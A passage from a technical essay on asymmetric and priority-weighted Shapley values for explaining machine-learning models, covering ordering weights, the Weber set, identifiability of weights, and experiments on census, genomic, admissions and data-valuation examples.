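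$X_3$ can thus come before both of the other features or after both, but never between them. Arrows alone could not impose this restriction, because an arrow between $X_3$ and either of the others would exclude one of the two remaining orders, and without a new arrow, the order 1, 3, 2 would still be possible. The attributions are $(0.333, 0.083, 0.333)$. Priorities, however large, never remove or reverse an arrow already in the graph.

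### Uncertain and conflicting priorities

An arrow in the Priority-Aware value is still absolute. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues relaxed this in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, which penalises an order for breaking a priority instead of excluding it. The user gives each arrow from $i$ to $j$ a strength $\omega_{ij}$. If all features have equal weights, an order's weight is

$$w(\pi)\propto\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{i\ne j}\omega_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[\,j\text{ comes before }i\text{ in }\pi\,]\Big).$$

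The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if $j$ comes before $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total strength of the arrows that the order breaks. The parameter $\beta$ controls how much breaking arrows lowers an order's weight. At $\beta=0$, all orders have the same weight. As $\beta$ grows, the arrows of an acyclic graph approach strict precedence constraints.

Suppose an analyst thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that $X_1$ should come before $X_2$. With a single arrow, we can express this by setting its strength so that $e^{-\beta\omega_{12}}=1/3$. The attributions are then $(0.200, 0.146, 0.404)$, which is 3/4 of the attributions with $X_1$ first plus 1/4 of those with $X_2$ first. If the uncertainty is about which feature causes the other, it seems more informative to report the two explanations separately, since the average describes neither case.

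The new method also allows cycles, which an ordinary precedence graph can't contain. Suppose that $X_1$ should precede $X_2$, $X_2$ should precede $X_3$, and $X_3$ should precede $X_1$, all with equal strength. The orders (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) each break one of these priorities, and the other three orders break two. For a very large $\beta$, only the first three orders remain. These are the even orders from earlier, with attributions of $(0.200, 0.133, 0.417)$, and no precedence graph permits exactly these three.

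If the features also have individual weights, we again build the order from the back. Every feature is now available at every step, but the method discounts a feature's weight according to the priorities that choosing it would break. The method reduces to the Priority-Aware value when the graph is acyclic and $\beta$ is very large. Cyclic graphs can behave differently. Lee and colleagues give an example with five players in which deleting the weakest arrow of a cycle leaves the same orders that survive under the method, but the Priority-Aware value gives those orders different weights than the method does.

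Cycles are common when priorities come from votes. Lee and colleagues divided credit among 20 older chatbots, where $v(S)$ was the quality of the answers that a language model assembled from the responses of the chatbots in $S$. They drew the arrows from human votes between pairs of chatbots, and the arrows contained cycles. GPT-4's credit was 1.26 when all orders had equal weight and 6.85 with the strongest penalty for contradicting the votes. Its credit fell to 1.05 when they combined this penalty with an equally strong preference for putting open-source models early.

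### Keeping groups of features together

Sometimes the analyst knows which features belong together but not which should come first. Owen's coalition value, proposed in 1977, handles this case. We randomly order the groups and then randomly order the features within each group, so no outside feature can enter between two members of a group.

Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ form a group and $X_3$ is on its own. Four orders remain, with $X_3$ either first or last, and they have equal weights. The attributions are $(0.150, 0.225, 0.375)$. The group gets 0.375 in total, the same as its ordinary Shapley value if it were treated as a single feature.

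This is another random-order value that neither priorities for single features nor a precedence graph can produce. Every pair divides its dividend equally, so the priorities would have to be equal, but equal priorities would give $X_3$ 1/3 of the dividend of $\{1,2,3\}$ and it gets 1/2. A precedence graph couldn't contain any arrows, because each feature sometimes comes before each of the others.

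Groups can also prevent a precedence relation between two features from changing the attribution of a third. When we required $X_1$ to come before $X_2$ without grouping them, the attribution of $X_3$ changed from 0.408 to 0.400. If we add the same requirement inside the group, only the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 remain, and the attributions are $(0.300, 0.075, 0.375)$. The causal knowledge about $X_1$ and $X_2$ now changes only how they divide their joint credit.

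### Weights that depend on the data

Statisticians met the same problem when dividing the explained variance of a linear regression among correlated inputs. Here $v(S)$ is $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that a regression on the inputs in $S$ explains. In 1980, Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold proposed averaging the increase in $R^2$ from each input over all orders with equal weights, which gives the Shapley value of $R^2$. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) shows that with two inputs, each gets the variance that only it can explain plus half of the part they share.

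An input with a regression coefficient of zero can therefore still get credit because it correlates with an input that matters. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) describes how Barry Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition avoids this, and extends the method to non-linear models. Feldman's method also averages over orders, but it computes the ordering weights from the data.

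Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the formula for the weights. Let $\ell(A)=v(N)-v(N\setminus A)$ be the explained variance that we lose by removing the inputs in $A$. When all these losses are positive,

$$w(\pi)\propto\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\ell(\{\text{last }k\text{ inputs of }\pi\})}.$$

An order gets more weight if removing its last inputs loses little, so nearly redundant inputs tend to come last and get little credit. With two inputs of equal variance and coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$, input 1 comes first with probability $b_1^2/(b_1^2+b_2^2)$. Averaging over both orders with these weights splits the explained variance between the inputs in the ratio $b_1^2:b_2^2$. If one coefficient is exactly zero, we have to take a limit, and that input gets no credit.

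Cho and Joseph illustrate the difference with the output $X_1+X_2+0.001X_3$. All inputs have the same variance, $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $X_2$ is independent of both. Equal weights on all orders attribute about 20% of the output's variance to $X_3$, while the data-dependent weights attribute 0.00005% to it.

This is useful for finding inputs that the model hardly uses, but it gives no information about causes. If $X_3$ causes $X_1$, an analyst may want to put $X_3$ first, which would give it about 41% of the variance.

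Data-dependent weights also break linearity. Suppose two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have unit variance and a correlation of 0.6, and we want to explain two outputs, $X_1$ and $X_1+X_2$. We measure explained variance in absolute units so that we can add the two value functions.

| Value function | Chance that $X_1$ enters first | To $X_1$ | To $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X_1$ | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
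| Variance of $X_1+X_2$ | 1/2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sum of the two value functions | 2/3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A linear rule would give 2.6 and 1.6 for the sum. The total of 4.2 is correct in both cases because efficiency holds in every order, but the weights change from one row to the next.

For each value function, the result is still an average of marginal contributions over orders. But no single set of ordering weights reproduces the method for every value function, so it is not a random-order value. The same applies to weighted Shapley values if we calculate the priorities from $v$. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) study a value of this kind and describe it as non-linear.

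## How much does the choice of weights change an explanation?

In the three-feature example, the attribution of $X_1$ can be anything from 0 to 0.40, depending on the ordering weights. But the three attributions can't be chosen independently. $X_1$ gets its maximum of 0.40 only if all the weight is on the order 3, 1, 2, and then $X_2$ must get 0.10 and $X_3$ 0.25.

The Weber set reflects these links. It is the set of all attributions that the weights can produce for a given $v$, and it equals the convex hull of the single-order attributions, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In the example, the six orders give five different points, since 2, 1, 3 and 2, 3, 1 give the same attributions. Four are the corners of a quadrilateral, and the fifth, from the order 1, 3, 2, lies inside it.

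A comparison between attributions holds for all weights exactly when it holds in each individual order. For instance, $X_2$ gets at least a quarter of what $X_1$ gets in each of the six orders, so the same is true for any choice of weights.

If $X_1$ must precede $X_2$, the three remaining orders form a triangle with 1/15 of the quadrilateral's area. $X_1$ gets at least twice as much as $X_2$ everywhere in the triangle, so an analyst can rank these two features without deciding how to weight the three orders. If $X_2$ must precede $X_1$, $X_1$ gets nothing and $X_2$ gets at least 0.25. Putting causes or effects first therefore determines which of the two looks more important, but putting causes first doesn't determine whether $X_1$ gets more than $X_3$.

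### When the weights make no difference

The weights have no effect on a feature's attribution exactly when every dividend it shares with other features is zero. Feature $i$ then gets only its own dividend, $d(\{i\})$, in every order.

For the converse, suppose that feature $i$ gets the same attribution under all weights. Then it gets the same amount in every order, so its marginal contribution to every set is the same. Its contribution to $\{j\}$ exceeds its contribution to the empty set by $d(\{i,j\})$, which must therefore be zero. Its contribution to $\{j,k\}$ exceeds its contribution to the empty set by $d(\{i,j\})+d(\{i,k\})+d(\{i,j,k\})$. The first two terms are zero, so the third must be too. The same argument works for larger sets.

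Under the on-manifold value function, shared dividends come from interactions in the model or from dependence between features. If all features are independent and the model adds up a separate term for each, every choice of weights gives the ordinary Shapley value.

Changing the example's model from $x_2x_3$ to $x_2+x_3$ shows both effects. $X_3$ no longer interacts with $X_2$, and it is independent of the other features, so it gets 0.50 under all weights. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are still dependent, so $X_1$ can get from 0 to 0.40 and $X_2$ from 0.10 to 0.50. If $X_1$ were independent of $X_2$ as well, the attributions would be $(0, 0.50, 0.50)$ under all weights.

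Dependence and interaction can also combine to produce a dividend. In the original example, $X_1$ and $X_3$ share a dividend of 0.20, although they are independent and the model never uses $X_1$. The dividend arises because $X_1$ carries information about $X_2$, which interacts with $X_3$.

### Could the core narrow the choice?

The axioms allow the whole Weber set, so one might look for a further condition on the attributions themselves. The best-known candidate in economics is the core. A division $x$ of the proceeds is in the core if it adds up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ and gives every set of players at least what that set could earn alone:

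$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-v(\emptyset)\quad\text{for every }S\subseteq N.$$

A division is in the core if no set of players could earn more than its share by leaving. In the glove game, the only division in the core gives Ann the whole dollar. Bob can't get anything because Ann and Cara can earn the dollar without him, and Cara can't get anything because Ann and Bob can earn it without her.

In the three-feature example, the core is empty. $X_2$ and $X_3$ together raise the expected output by the full 0.75, so they would have to get all of it. But $X_1$ alone raises the expected output by 0.20, so $X_1$ would have to get at least 0.20. The two requirements conflict because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are substitutes. The conflict is clearer in the gene example, where the variant and the deficiency would each need 1/2 but there is only 1/2 to share.

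The core therefore gives no guidance for many models with overlapping features. I doubt it would be a good guide even where it exists, because features can't threaten to leave a model.

It does help to show how the families of attributions fit together. Dehez brings together results by several game theorists that give the following chain:

$$\text{core}\;\subseteq\;\text{weighted Shapley values}\;\subseteq\;\text{Weber set}\;\subseteq\;\text{Harsanyi set}.$$

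The weighted Shapley values here include those with zero weights. They don't always form a convex set, so the average of two weighted Shapley explanations may not be a weighted Shapley explanation.

The Harsanyi set contains everything we can get by dividing each dividend among its members in any non-negative shares. Derks, Haller and Peters call it the selectope in *The selectope for cooperative games* (2000). They start from the rules that give each whole dividend to one member, and take the convex hull of the results. The three-feature example has 24 such rules but only six orders, and the rules give wider ranges than the orders do.

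| Feature | Range in the Weber set | Range in the Harsanyi set |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 to 0.40 | −0.20 to 0.40 |
| $X_2$ | 0.05 to 0.50 | −0.15 to 0.50 |
| $X_3$ | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.70 |

The first three sets in the chain coincide if $v$ is convex, meaning that a feature's marginal contribution never shrinks as more features precede it. All four coincide if no dividend shared by two or more features is negative. Suppose a model outputs $x_1x_3$ for two independent fair coins that both came up 1. The only shared dividend is 0.25, and all four sets contain exactly the divisions between $(0.25, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.25)$. When features overlap, some shared dividends are usually negative, and the sets differ.

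### Different weights with the same attributions

Many sets of weights can give the same explanation. In the three-feature example, an analyst who puts all the weight on the order 1, 3, 2 gets $(0.20, 0.10, 0.45)$. Another analyst gets the same result by putting a weight of 0.8 on the order 1, 2, 3 and 0.1 on each of the orders 3, 1, 2 and 3, 2, 1. On most other models, the two analysts would get different explanations.

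With four or more features, different weights can give the same attributions for every model. The even orders were one example. In a simpler one, equal weights on the orders (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 4, 3) give the same attributions as equal weights on (1, 2, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 3, 4).

In all four orders, $X_1$ and $X_2$ enter before $X_3$ and $X_4$. Under either pair of orders, $X_1$ enters first half of the time and second otherwise, and $X_3$ enters third half of the time and last otherwise. The pairs differ only in that $X_3$ precedes $X_4$ exactly when $X_1$ precedes $X_2$ in the first pair, and exactly when $X_2$ precedes $X_1$ in the second. Both pairs give the same attributions, because a feature's marginal contribution depends on which features came before it and not on their order.

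Economists know this example from random-utility models, in which each person in a population ranks all the options and chooses the highest-ranked one on offer. Researchers observe how often people choose each option from each menu and want to infer how common each ranking is. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) discusses an example that Fishburn published in 1998, in which a population split equally between the rankings $abcd$ and $badc$ makes the same choices as one split equally between $abdc$ and $bacd$.

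The mathematics is the same in both problems. Falmagne proved in 1978 that two distributions over rankings lead to the same choices exactly when, for each option and each set, they give the same probability that the options ranked above it are exactly that set. If we replace options with features, these are the probabilities $q_i(S)$ that determine the attributions. Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, note that Monderer used Weber's theorem on random-order values in 1992 to give a new proof of Falmagne's main theorem on these models.

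Results about rankings therefore also apply to ordering weights. Turansick's paper implies that the attribution rule determines the weights if there are at most three features, but not if there are four or more and every order has positive weight. The weights are unique except when two orders with positive weight begin with the same set of features but arrange both that set and the remaining features differently. The three permitted orders of age, education, occupation and marital status contain no such pair, so different weights on them always give different attribution rules.

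When there is such a pair, we can swap the endings of the two orders without changing any attribution. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, prove that a finite series of these swaps, each of which may move only part of the weight, can turn any weights into any others with the same attributions. In their example with six items, equal weights on 123456, 215634 and 342165 give the same attributions as equal weights on 125634, 213465 and 342156, but it takes two swaps to get from one to the other.

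We can measure the redundancy by counting free parameters. There are $n!$ ordering weights that have to add up to 1, which leaves $n!-1$ parameters. Counting the pipes and junctions of the flow network, as we did for ten features, shows that the attribution rule has

$$n\,2^{n-1}-2^n+1=(n-2)\,2^{n-1}+1$$

parameters.

| Features | Parameters in the weights | Parameters in the attribution rule |
|---|---|---|
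| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 4,097 |

Doignon and Saito prove that the number of free parameters is pipes minus junctions plus one for any network without loops. The formula also holds under precedence constraints, once we remove the pipes and junctions that no permitted order uses. In the census example of Frye and colleagues, the two blocks of four and eight features permit 967,680 orders, but the attribution rule has only 786 free parameters.

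Permitting fewer orders can make the weights recoverable, but with many features we would have to exclude almost all orders. Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, show that the share of rankings a model can include while keeping its weights recoverable falls rapidly to zero as the number of options grows. With ten features, we could permit at most 4,098 of the 3,628,800 orders if the permitted orders can have any weights.

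An analyst who needs a single representative set of weights can use the random walk from the proof of Weber's theorem. In the four-feature example, it gives each of the four orders a weight of 1/4.

### How much does the precedence graph matter in practice?

The evidence from real data comes mainly from a test Lee and colleagues ran with the Priority-Aware value. They trained a network to predict income from 12 census features and computed global on-manifold attributions.

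Lee and colleagues first compared the two blocks that Frye and colleagues used with the more detailed graph of 26 arrows, giving all permitted orders equal weight both times. The attributions changed noticeably, and they warn that a coarse graph may significantly alter the results.

The detailed graph fixes the order of 11 pairs of features within the second block, such as education and occupation, and cuts the number of permitted orders from 967,680 to 9,648. But it also drops the blocks' requirement that race and native country come before marital status and household relationship, so it isn't simply a finer version of the blocks. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

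Lee and colleagues then altered the detailed graph one arrow at a time. Of the 26 arrows, 14 follow from the others, so removing any one of those changes nothing. They deleted each of the remaining 12 in turn, and separately tried 20 random additions, such as an arrow from marital status to occupation. They measured each effect by treating the 12 attributions as a vector and dividing the length of the change by the length of the original vector.

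Most of these changes produced a shift below 0.05, and the correlation between the old and new attributions was above 0.97. Changing a few of the arrows had a larger effect, as did splitting the graph into two equal parts by deleting a set of arrows. For comparison, deleting the only arrow in the three-feature example, from $X_1$ to $X_2$, gives a shift of 0.37.

These results suggest that a small mistake in a large graph often does little harm. But features with large attributions dominate the measure. If a feature's attribution is a twentieth of the length of the vector, a shift of 0.05 could reduce it to zero. An auditor interested in one sensitive feature, such as sex or race, should therefore check how that feature's attribution changes.

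The size of the shift was closely related to how much the alteration changed the probability that one feature comes before another, averaged over all pairs. This average change is a useful first check because calculating it doesn't require running the model, but it can miss some changes. When we grouped $X_1$ with $X_2$ in the three-feature example, every pair was still equally likely to come in either order, but the attribution of $X_3$ fell from 0.408 to 0.375.

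### Moving one feature earlier or later

Lee and colleagues also propose a test called priority sweeping, which keeps the graph fixed and varies one feature's priority weight while the others stay at 1. For the census data, they varied each weight from 1/256 (in effect, as early as possible) to 256 (as late as possible).

Age, sex and race lost credit when they entered later, while native country, household relationship and occupation gained credit. The attributions for native country and household relationship changed the most with the weights, and those for marital status and capital loss were among the most stable.

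The attributions of some features both rose and fell over the sweep. Capital gain's attribution, for example, was higher at both ends than in the middle. To explain this, Lee and colleagues grouped the feature orders by whether marital status and capital loss came before capital gain.

| Already known when capital gain enters | Share of orders | Average marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status but not capital loss | 39% | 0.0166 |
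| Both | 46% | 0.0181 |
| Neither | 11% | 0.0184 |
| Capital loss but not marital status | 4% | 0.0204 |

Capital gain adds less when marital status is known and more when capital loss is known. With a very small weight, it enters seventh in every order, right after the six features that must precede it, so neither marital status nor capital loss is known. With a very large weight, it enters last, so both are known. With weights in between, it often enters after marital status but before capital loss, where it adds the least. Capital gain adds a similar amount at the two extremes, so an analyst who tried only those would think that its position hardly mattered.

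A sweep changes only one weight at a time, so it doesn't cover every attribution that the graph allows. If $X_1$ must precede $X_2$ in the three-feature example, sweeping the weight of $X_1$ moves its attribution between 0.20 and 0.333. Other weights on the three allowed orders can raise that attribution to 0.40.

A feature's full range runs from its smallest to its largest marginal contribution over all the sets of features that can precede it in a permitted order. With 12 features and no ordering constraints, each feature has 2,048 such sets. A precedence graph reduces that number.

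### Choosing the weights to suit a conclusion

Suppose a company wants to show that its model barely depends on a protected feature. It could calculate the feature's marginal contribution to every set, look for an order in which the contribution is close to zero, and present a causal story that justifies this order. In the three-feature example, the company could reduce the attribution of $X_1$ to 0 by putting $X_2$ first, and a critic could raise it to 0.40 with the order 3, 1, 2. Both could point to fixed ordering weights that satisfy all four axioms.

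Picking new weights for each model in this way violates linearity, but a single explanation doesn't show this. The explanation doesn't reveal the weights either, since many different weights could have produced it.

The incentives are strongest when attributions determine payments. In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, eight providers each supplied 100 images of handwritten digits for training a classifier. Seven had derived theirs, directly or indirectly, from the original owner's. With equal weights on all orders, the owner got 0.096 of a total of about 0.81 in test accuracy. When the owner's images had to come before everything derived from them, the owner got 0.527. The experimenters knew who had copied whom, so this order had a factual basis. In a real market, the owner would have good reason to claim priority, and the other providers good reason to dispute it.

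The Weber set limits how much the choice of weights can change an explanation. In the three-feature example, no weights can bring the credit for $X_3$ below 0.25. The total credit is also fixed, so a company that moves credit away from one feature has to give it to others, which may be just as awkward to explain.

Publishing the precedence graph before computing any attributions is probably the most useful safeguard. Outsiders can dispute an arrow from education to occupation more easily than a bare list of weights. The company could then report the range of each feature's attribution over all the permitted orders, along with a single value.

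If everyone had to use the ordinary Shapley value, the company could no longer choose the weights, but it could still choose the value function. With an off-manifold value function, it could report 0 for $X_1$ under any weights.

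## What have these explanations shown on real and synthetic data?

Most experiments with asymmetric Shapley values explain the same model twice, once with all feature orders weighted equally and once with known causes first, to show how much the credit given to each feature changes. Few experiments test whether the second explanation is better, which requires a reference such as data generated by a known rule or the accuracy of models trained on fewer features.

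### Sex and income in the census data

Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on 12 census features to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The network was right for 84.7% of the people in the test data. They then computed global on-manifold attributions twice, first weighting all feature orders equally and then placing the four demographic features (age, sex, native country and race) before the other eight.

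Sex had a fairly small value with equal weights, but when the demographic features came first, it had the largest value of all 12 features, about three percentage points of accuracy. Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts income fairly well by itself because it predicts several features in the second block, such as marital status, occupation and weekly working hours.

The three points attributed to sex are at least a seventh of the accuracy divided among the 12 features. About 76% of people fall in one income class and 24% in the other, so someone who ignored the features and drew labels at random in these proportions would be right 64% of the time. That leaves roughly 21 points at most to divide among the features.

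The value measures how much we learn about the network's prediction from a person's sex when we otherwise know at most their age, race and native country. It doesn't show that the network uses the column for sex, because household relationship also reveals a person's sex, through "husband" and "wife". Similarly, the on-manifold value for body mass index didn't show that the mortality model used body mass index.

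In the census data, none of the four demographic features lost credit when moved to the front of the ordering. This doesn't hold in general, since $X_3$ in the three-feature example loses credit when it comes first.

Frye and colleagues had no outside standard against which to check the census values. Their error bars cover the noise from drawing a million random samples, but not mistakes in the additional networks that learned how the features occur together. The values also depend on the choice of blocks, since Lee and colleagues got noticeably different ones from a more detailed graph.

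### Season and temperature in bike rentals

The worked example by Jullum and colleagues moves credit in a similar way. They trained a bike-rental model of 100 decision trees on 80% of 731 days. They then explained its predictions for the remaining 146 days, with the blocks in the order date, season, weather.

With equal weights, temperature got much of the credit, and the values of the main season feature were close to zero. With the ordered blocks, the season feature often got large values, and temperature's were near zero. This is plausible, because we can guess the temperature fairly well from the time of year. Temperature also shares its block with "felt temperature", which carries much of the same information, so the two divide whatever credit remains.

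Jullum and colleagues also kept the order fixed and replaced the on-manifold value function with an interventional one, which made very little difference. In this example, the order mattered more than the choice between these two value functions.

The example demonstrates the software but doesn't test which explanation is better. All the versions assumed that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which can't be right for the season features because they are the sine and cosine of the time of year. Jullum and colleagues note that their results agree with those of Tom Heskes and colleagues from 2020, but they followed that analysis closely, using the same data and causal order, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

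### How much do genes add to a cancer prognosis?

Medical researchers often judge genetic data by adding it to a model that already uses clinical variables and checking how much the predictions improve. The improvement is often disappointingly small. In March 2026, van de Wiel and colleagues argued that this test can make genes look irrelevant when they are not.

The data cover 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 676 for training and 169 for testing. The main model is a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with separate settings for the gene measurements and the other variables. Its three genetic features are the activity levels of 500 genes (treated as a single feature), the tumour's molecular subtype, and a prediction of the tumour's stage from the genes. The other features are the actual tumour stage, the patient's age and gender, and the side of the bowel where the tumour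 is.

The measure of performance is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who relapses first. Guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754 and a model trained without any genetic features scored 0.731, so by the usual test the genes add only 0.023.

For the asymmetric values, all three genetic features had to come before tumour stage. This permits 1,260 of the 5,040 orders, and each permitted order had equal weight.

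| Feature | Equal weights on all orders | Genes before tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes (three features together) | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Total above 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

Most of the increase from 0.023 to 0.173 doesn't depend on asymmetry. Ordinary Shapley values already give the genes 0.130, because they don't always add the genes last. Putting the genes before tumour stage adds another 0.043. The genes' share also rose in two other kinds of model, from 0.122 to 0.170 in one and from 0.075 to 0.143 in the other.

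The 500 gene activity levels received little of the additional credit. Their value rose from 0.076 to 0.082, while the combined value of the molecular subtype and the predicted stage rose from 0.053 to 0.091. The predicted stage alone went from 0.025 to 0.048. It is a forecast of the actual stage, so it receives some of the actual stage's credit when it comes first.

The study's title calls the asymmetric value an "honest importance metric". Van de Wiel and colleagues argue that a test that leaves the genes out understates their importance, because correlated variables make up for much of the loss and the test doesn't account for how genes can affect survival through the state of the disease.

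I think "honest" is too strong, because the two numbers measure different things. A hospital that already knows a patient's tumour stage and is deciding whether to pay for a genetic test needs to know how much the test would add, and 0.023 is closer to that amount. The higher figure also depends on the assumption that the genes come first. That assumption is safest for inherited variants, but the study measured gene activity, which an advancing disease might also change.

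Van de Wiel and colleagues compared the attributions with real outcomes. They fitted a regression that predicts the test patients' survival from all the features' attributions, then checked how much worse the regression became when they left out a given feature's attributions. The attributions of the subtype and the predicted stage together made a significant difference when genes came first (p = 0.007), but not with equal weights (p = 0.10). This is evidence that the attributions carry information about survival. It doesn't show that the order is right, because moving information from tumour stage to the genes would make the genes look stronger in this test whether or not they came first in reality.

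They also ran a simulation in which they knew the order, because they wrote the equations. A gene $G$ affects the outcome directly and through a disease state $D$:

$$Y=G+C+2D^2+\text{noise},$$

where $C$ is an unrelated variable and $D$ depends mostly on $G$. A further variable correlates with $D$ but has no effect of its own. With equal weights, $G$ got 0.25 of the outcome's variance and $D$ got 0.50. With $G$ first, the figures were 0.48 and 0.26.

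The equations imply that a perfect model would give $G$ about 0.24 with equal weights and 0.46 with $G$ first, so the estimates were close to correct for each set of weights. The simulation supports the estimation method, but we can't use it to decide which of the two numbers to call the gene's importance.

### Can the method detect a planted bias?

In their college admissions experiment, Frye and colleagues knew whether the data were fair because they had generated the data themselves. The recorded features were gender, test score and department. In the fair version, admission depended only on the department and the test score. Men had an admission rate of 62% and women 38%, because most women applied to the more competitive department. (The printed formulas give women the higher rate, so the paper must have reversed a sign or a label.)

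In the unfair version, an unrecorded referral also raised an applicant's chances, and two-thirds of men but one-third of women had one. The overall rates hardly changed, at 64% for men and 36% for women, so they can't be used to tell which version is unfair.

Frye and colleagues trained one network on the fair version of the data and another on the unfair version. They then computed global attributions with department placed before gender, which leaves three possible feature orders. Gender's value vanished in the fair version but not in the unfair one. Ordinary Shapley values can't distinguish the two versions, because gender gets credit in both.

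We can see why by working out the values for a perfect model of the fair data. If gender enters before department, it indicates which department the applicant probably chose, which raises accuracy by almost 0.03, but if it enters after department, it adds nothing. Weighting the two orders equally gives gender a value of 0.014, although nobody discriminated.

For a perfect model of the unfair data, the formulas imply a value of only about 0.0045 for gender when department comes first, even though a man's chance of admission is 11 percentage points higher than a woman's within the same department. The value is small because accuracy depends on the square of this gap, so a small global value doesn't mean that the bias an auditor is looking for is small.

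The experiment is a real test because the right answer didn't come from the attributions. But it covers only one causal diagram, and the same check can give the wrong answer for other diagrams.

### Brain recordings and retrained models

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from electrical recordings of the brain. Each recording lasts one second and contains 178 readings. Seizures usually last at least 30 seconds, so a recording shows either a seizure throughout or none. The network classified 98.3% of the test recordings correctly.

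With all the weight on a single order of the features, from the first reading to the last, the asymmetric Shapley values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 readings. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

Frye and colleagues computed the ordinary Shapley values off the manifold and the asymmetric ones on it, so part of the difference in this comparison may come from the value function. Still, on-manifold Shapley values would probably be spread out too, since the recordings start at arbitrary moments and no part of them is systematically more informative.

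The values show that a short stretch of a recording contains nearly all the information that the network needs. The first 25 readings cover about a seventh of a second, and any other stretch of that length would probably do almost as well, so the result doesn't mean that the beginning is special. If we reversed the order, I would expect most of the credit to go to the end of the recording.

To check this, Frye and colleagues trained a separate network for each point in time, using only the readings up to that point, and repeated the training five times. The accuracy of these networks closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values. This is the strongest check in their paper because it compares the explanation with accuracies that can be measured without computing attributions.

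With a single order, the check also covers individual readings, because each reading's value is the difference between two consecutive totals. The check would tell us less about the census model, where we could train a network on the four demographic features and compare its accuracy with their total, but couldn't test the share assigned to sex this way.

### Dividing credit among sources of training data

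The same construction can divide credit among sources of training data, with $v(S)$ as the accuracy of a model trained on the data in $S$. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) put original data in the first block and anything derived from it in later blocks. They simulated 100 markets in which somebody added exact copies of the original data, which left the model's accuracy unchanged. With equal weights, the original data's share of the credit fell to a half after one round of copying and a third after two. With the originals first, the copies got nothing, which follows from the block totals. Lee and colleagues tested handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10) with eight data providers, including a copier and a "poisoner", who copied images but randomly changed their labels. For the digits, equal weights on all orders rewarded the copier, but the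 copier's value was negative when all data had to come after their sources. Giving the copier and the poisoner larger priority weights, which made them enter later, reduced their credit further. But Lee and colleagues chose these weights knowing who had copied or corrupted the data, so the test doesn't show that the method can identify an unknown copier or poisoner.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether asymmetric values lead to better decisions. In their test, a company owns some data and can add examples derived from them, such as slightly rotated images. They ranked these examples by estimated value, then measured accuracy on separate test data after adding the highest-ranked or removing the lowest-ranked, in 100 markets for each of three data sets. Values computed with the owned data first generally led to higher accuracy than ordinary Shapley values did. That order suits the decision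 because the company would always have its own data when it used the new examples.

In another test, a company bought one of three data sets in each of 30 rounds to train a language model further. Choosing by asymmetric values gave better final models than choosing at random or by the loss from leaving out each data set. However, each round's three data sets formed a single block, so their values were ordinary Shapley values, calculated from the model's current state. Zheng and colleagues did not compare these values with Shapley values over all 30 rounds, which would have required too many training runs. The test therefore supports averaging over orders within a round, but it can't show that putting the rounds in sequence led to better purchases.

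## Does a causal ordering make the attribution causal?

In the three-feature example, the model outputs $x_2x_3$ and never uses $X_1$, but $X_1$ still gets an attribution of 0.267 when it has to come before $X_2$. Whether we can read this number as the effect of $X_1$ on the prediction depends on why $X_1$ and $X_2$ are associated, and ordering weights express only part of that.

A causal ordering settles only one of the analyst's two separate choices. It sets the ordering weights, which determine which features we already know when we add a new one. The analyst must still choose the value function, which determines what we assume about the features we don't know yet.

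### Observing and intervening

Suppose again that $X_1$ is a gene variant and $X_2$ an enzyme deficiency. If we test a random person and find the variant, the probability of the deficiency rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the variant causes the deficiency, giving someone the variant by gene editing would also raise the probability to 0.9. But the variant may be harmless and sit close to the harmful gene on the chromosome, so that people tend to inherit both. Giving someone the variant would then leave the probability at 0.5.

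The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X_1=1)$ for setting a variable from outside, as opposed to observing its value. The interventional value function is the model's expected output when we set the known features in this way:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right].$$

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposed using this function to explain predictions. If we know the causal graph and there are no hidden common causes, we can compute it by fixing the known features and drawing the others in causal order, each from its distribution given its direct causes. The known features then influence the distributions of their effects but not of their causes, whereas in the on-manifold function they influence both.

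The difference shows up in a model that outputs $x_1+x_2$, whose average output is 1. If we observe that $X_2=1$, then $X_1$ is probably 1 too, and the expected output is 1.9. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and we set $X_2$ to 1 ourselves, $X_1$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the expected output is 1.5.

### Four causal stories for the same data

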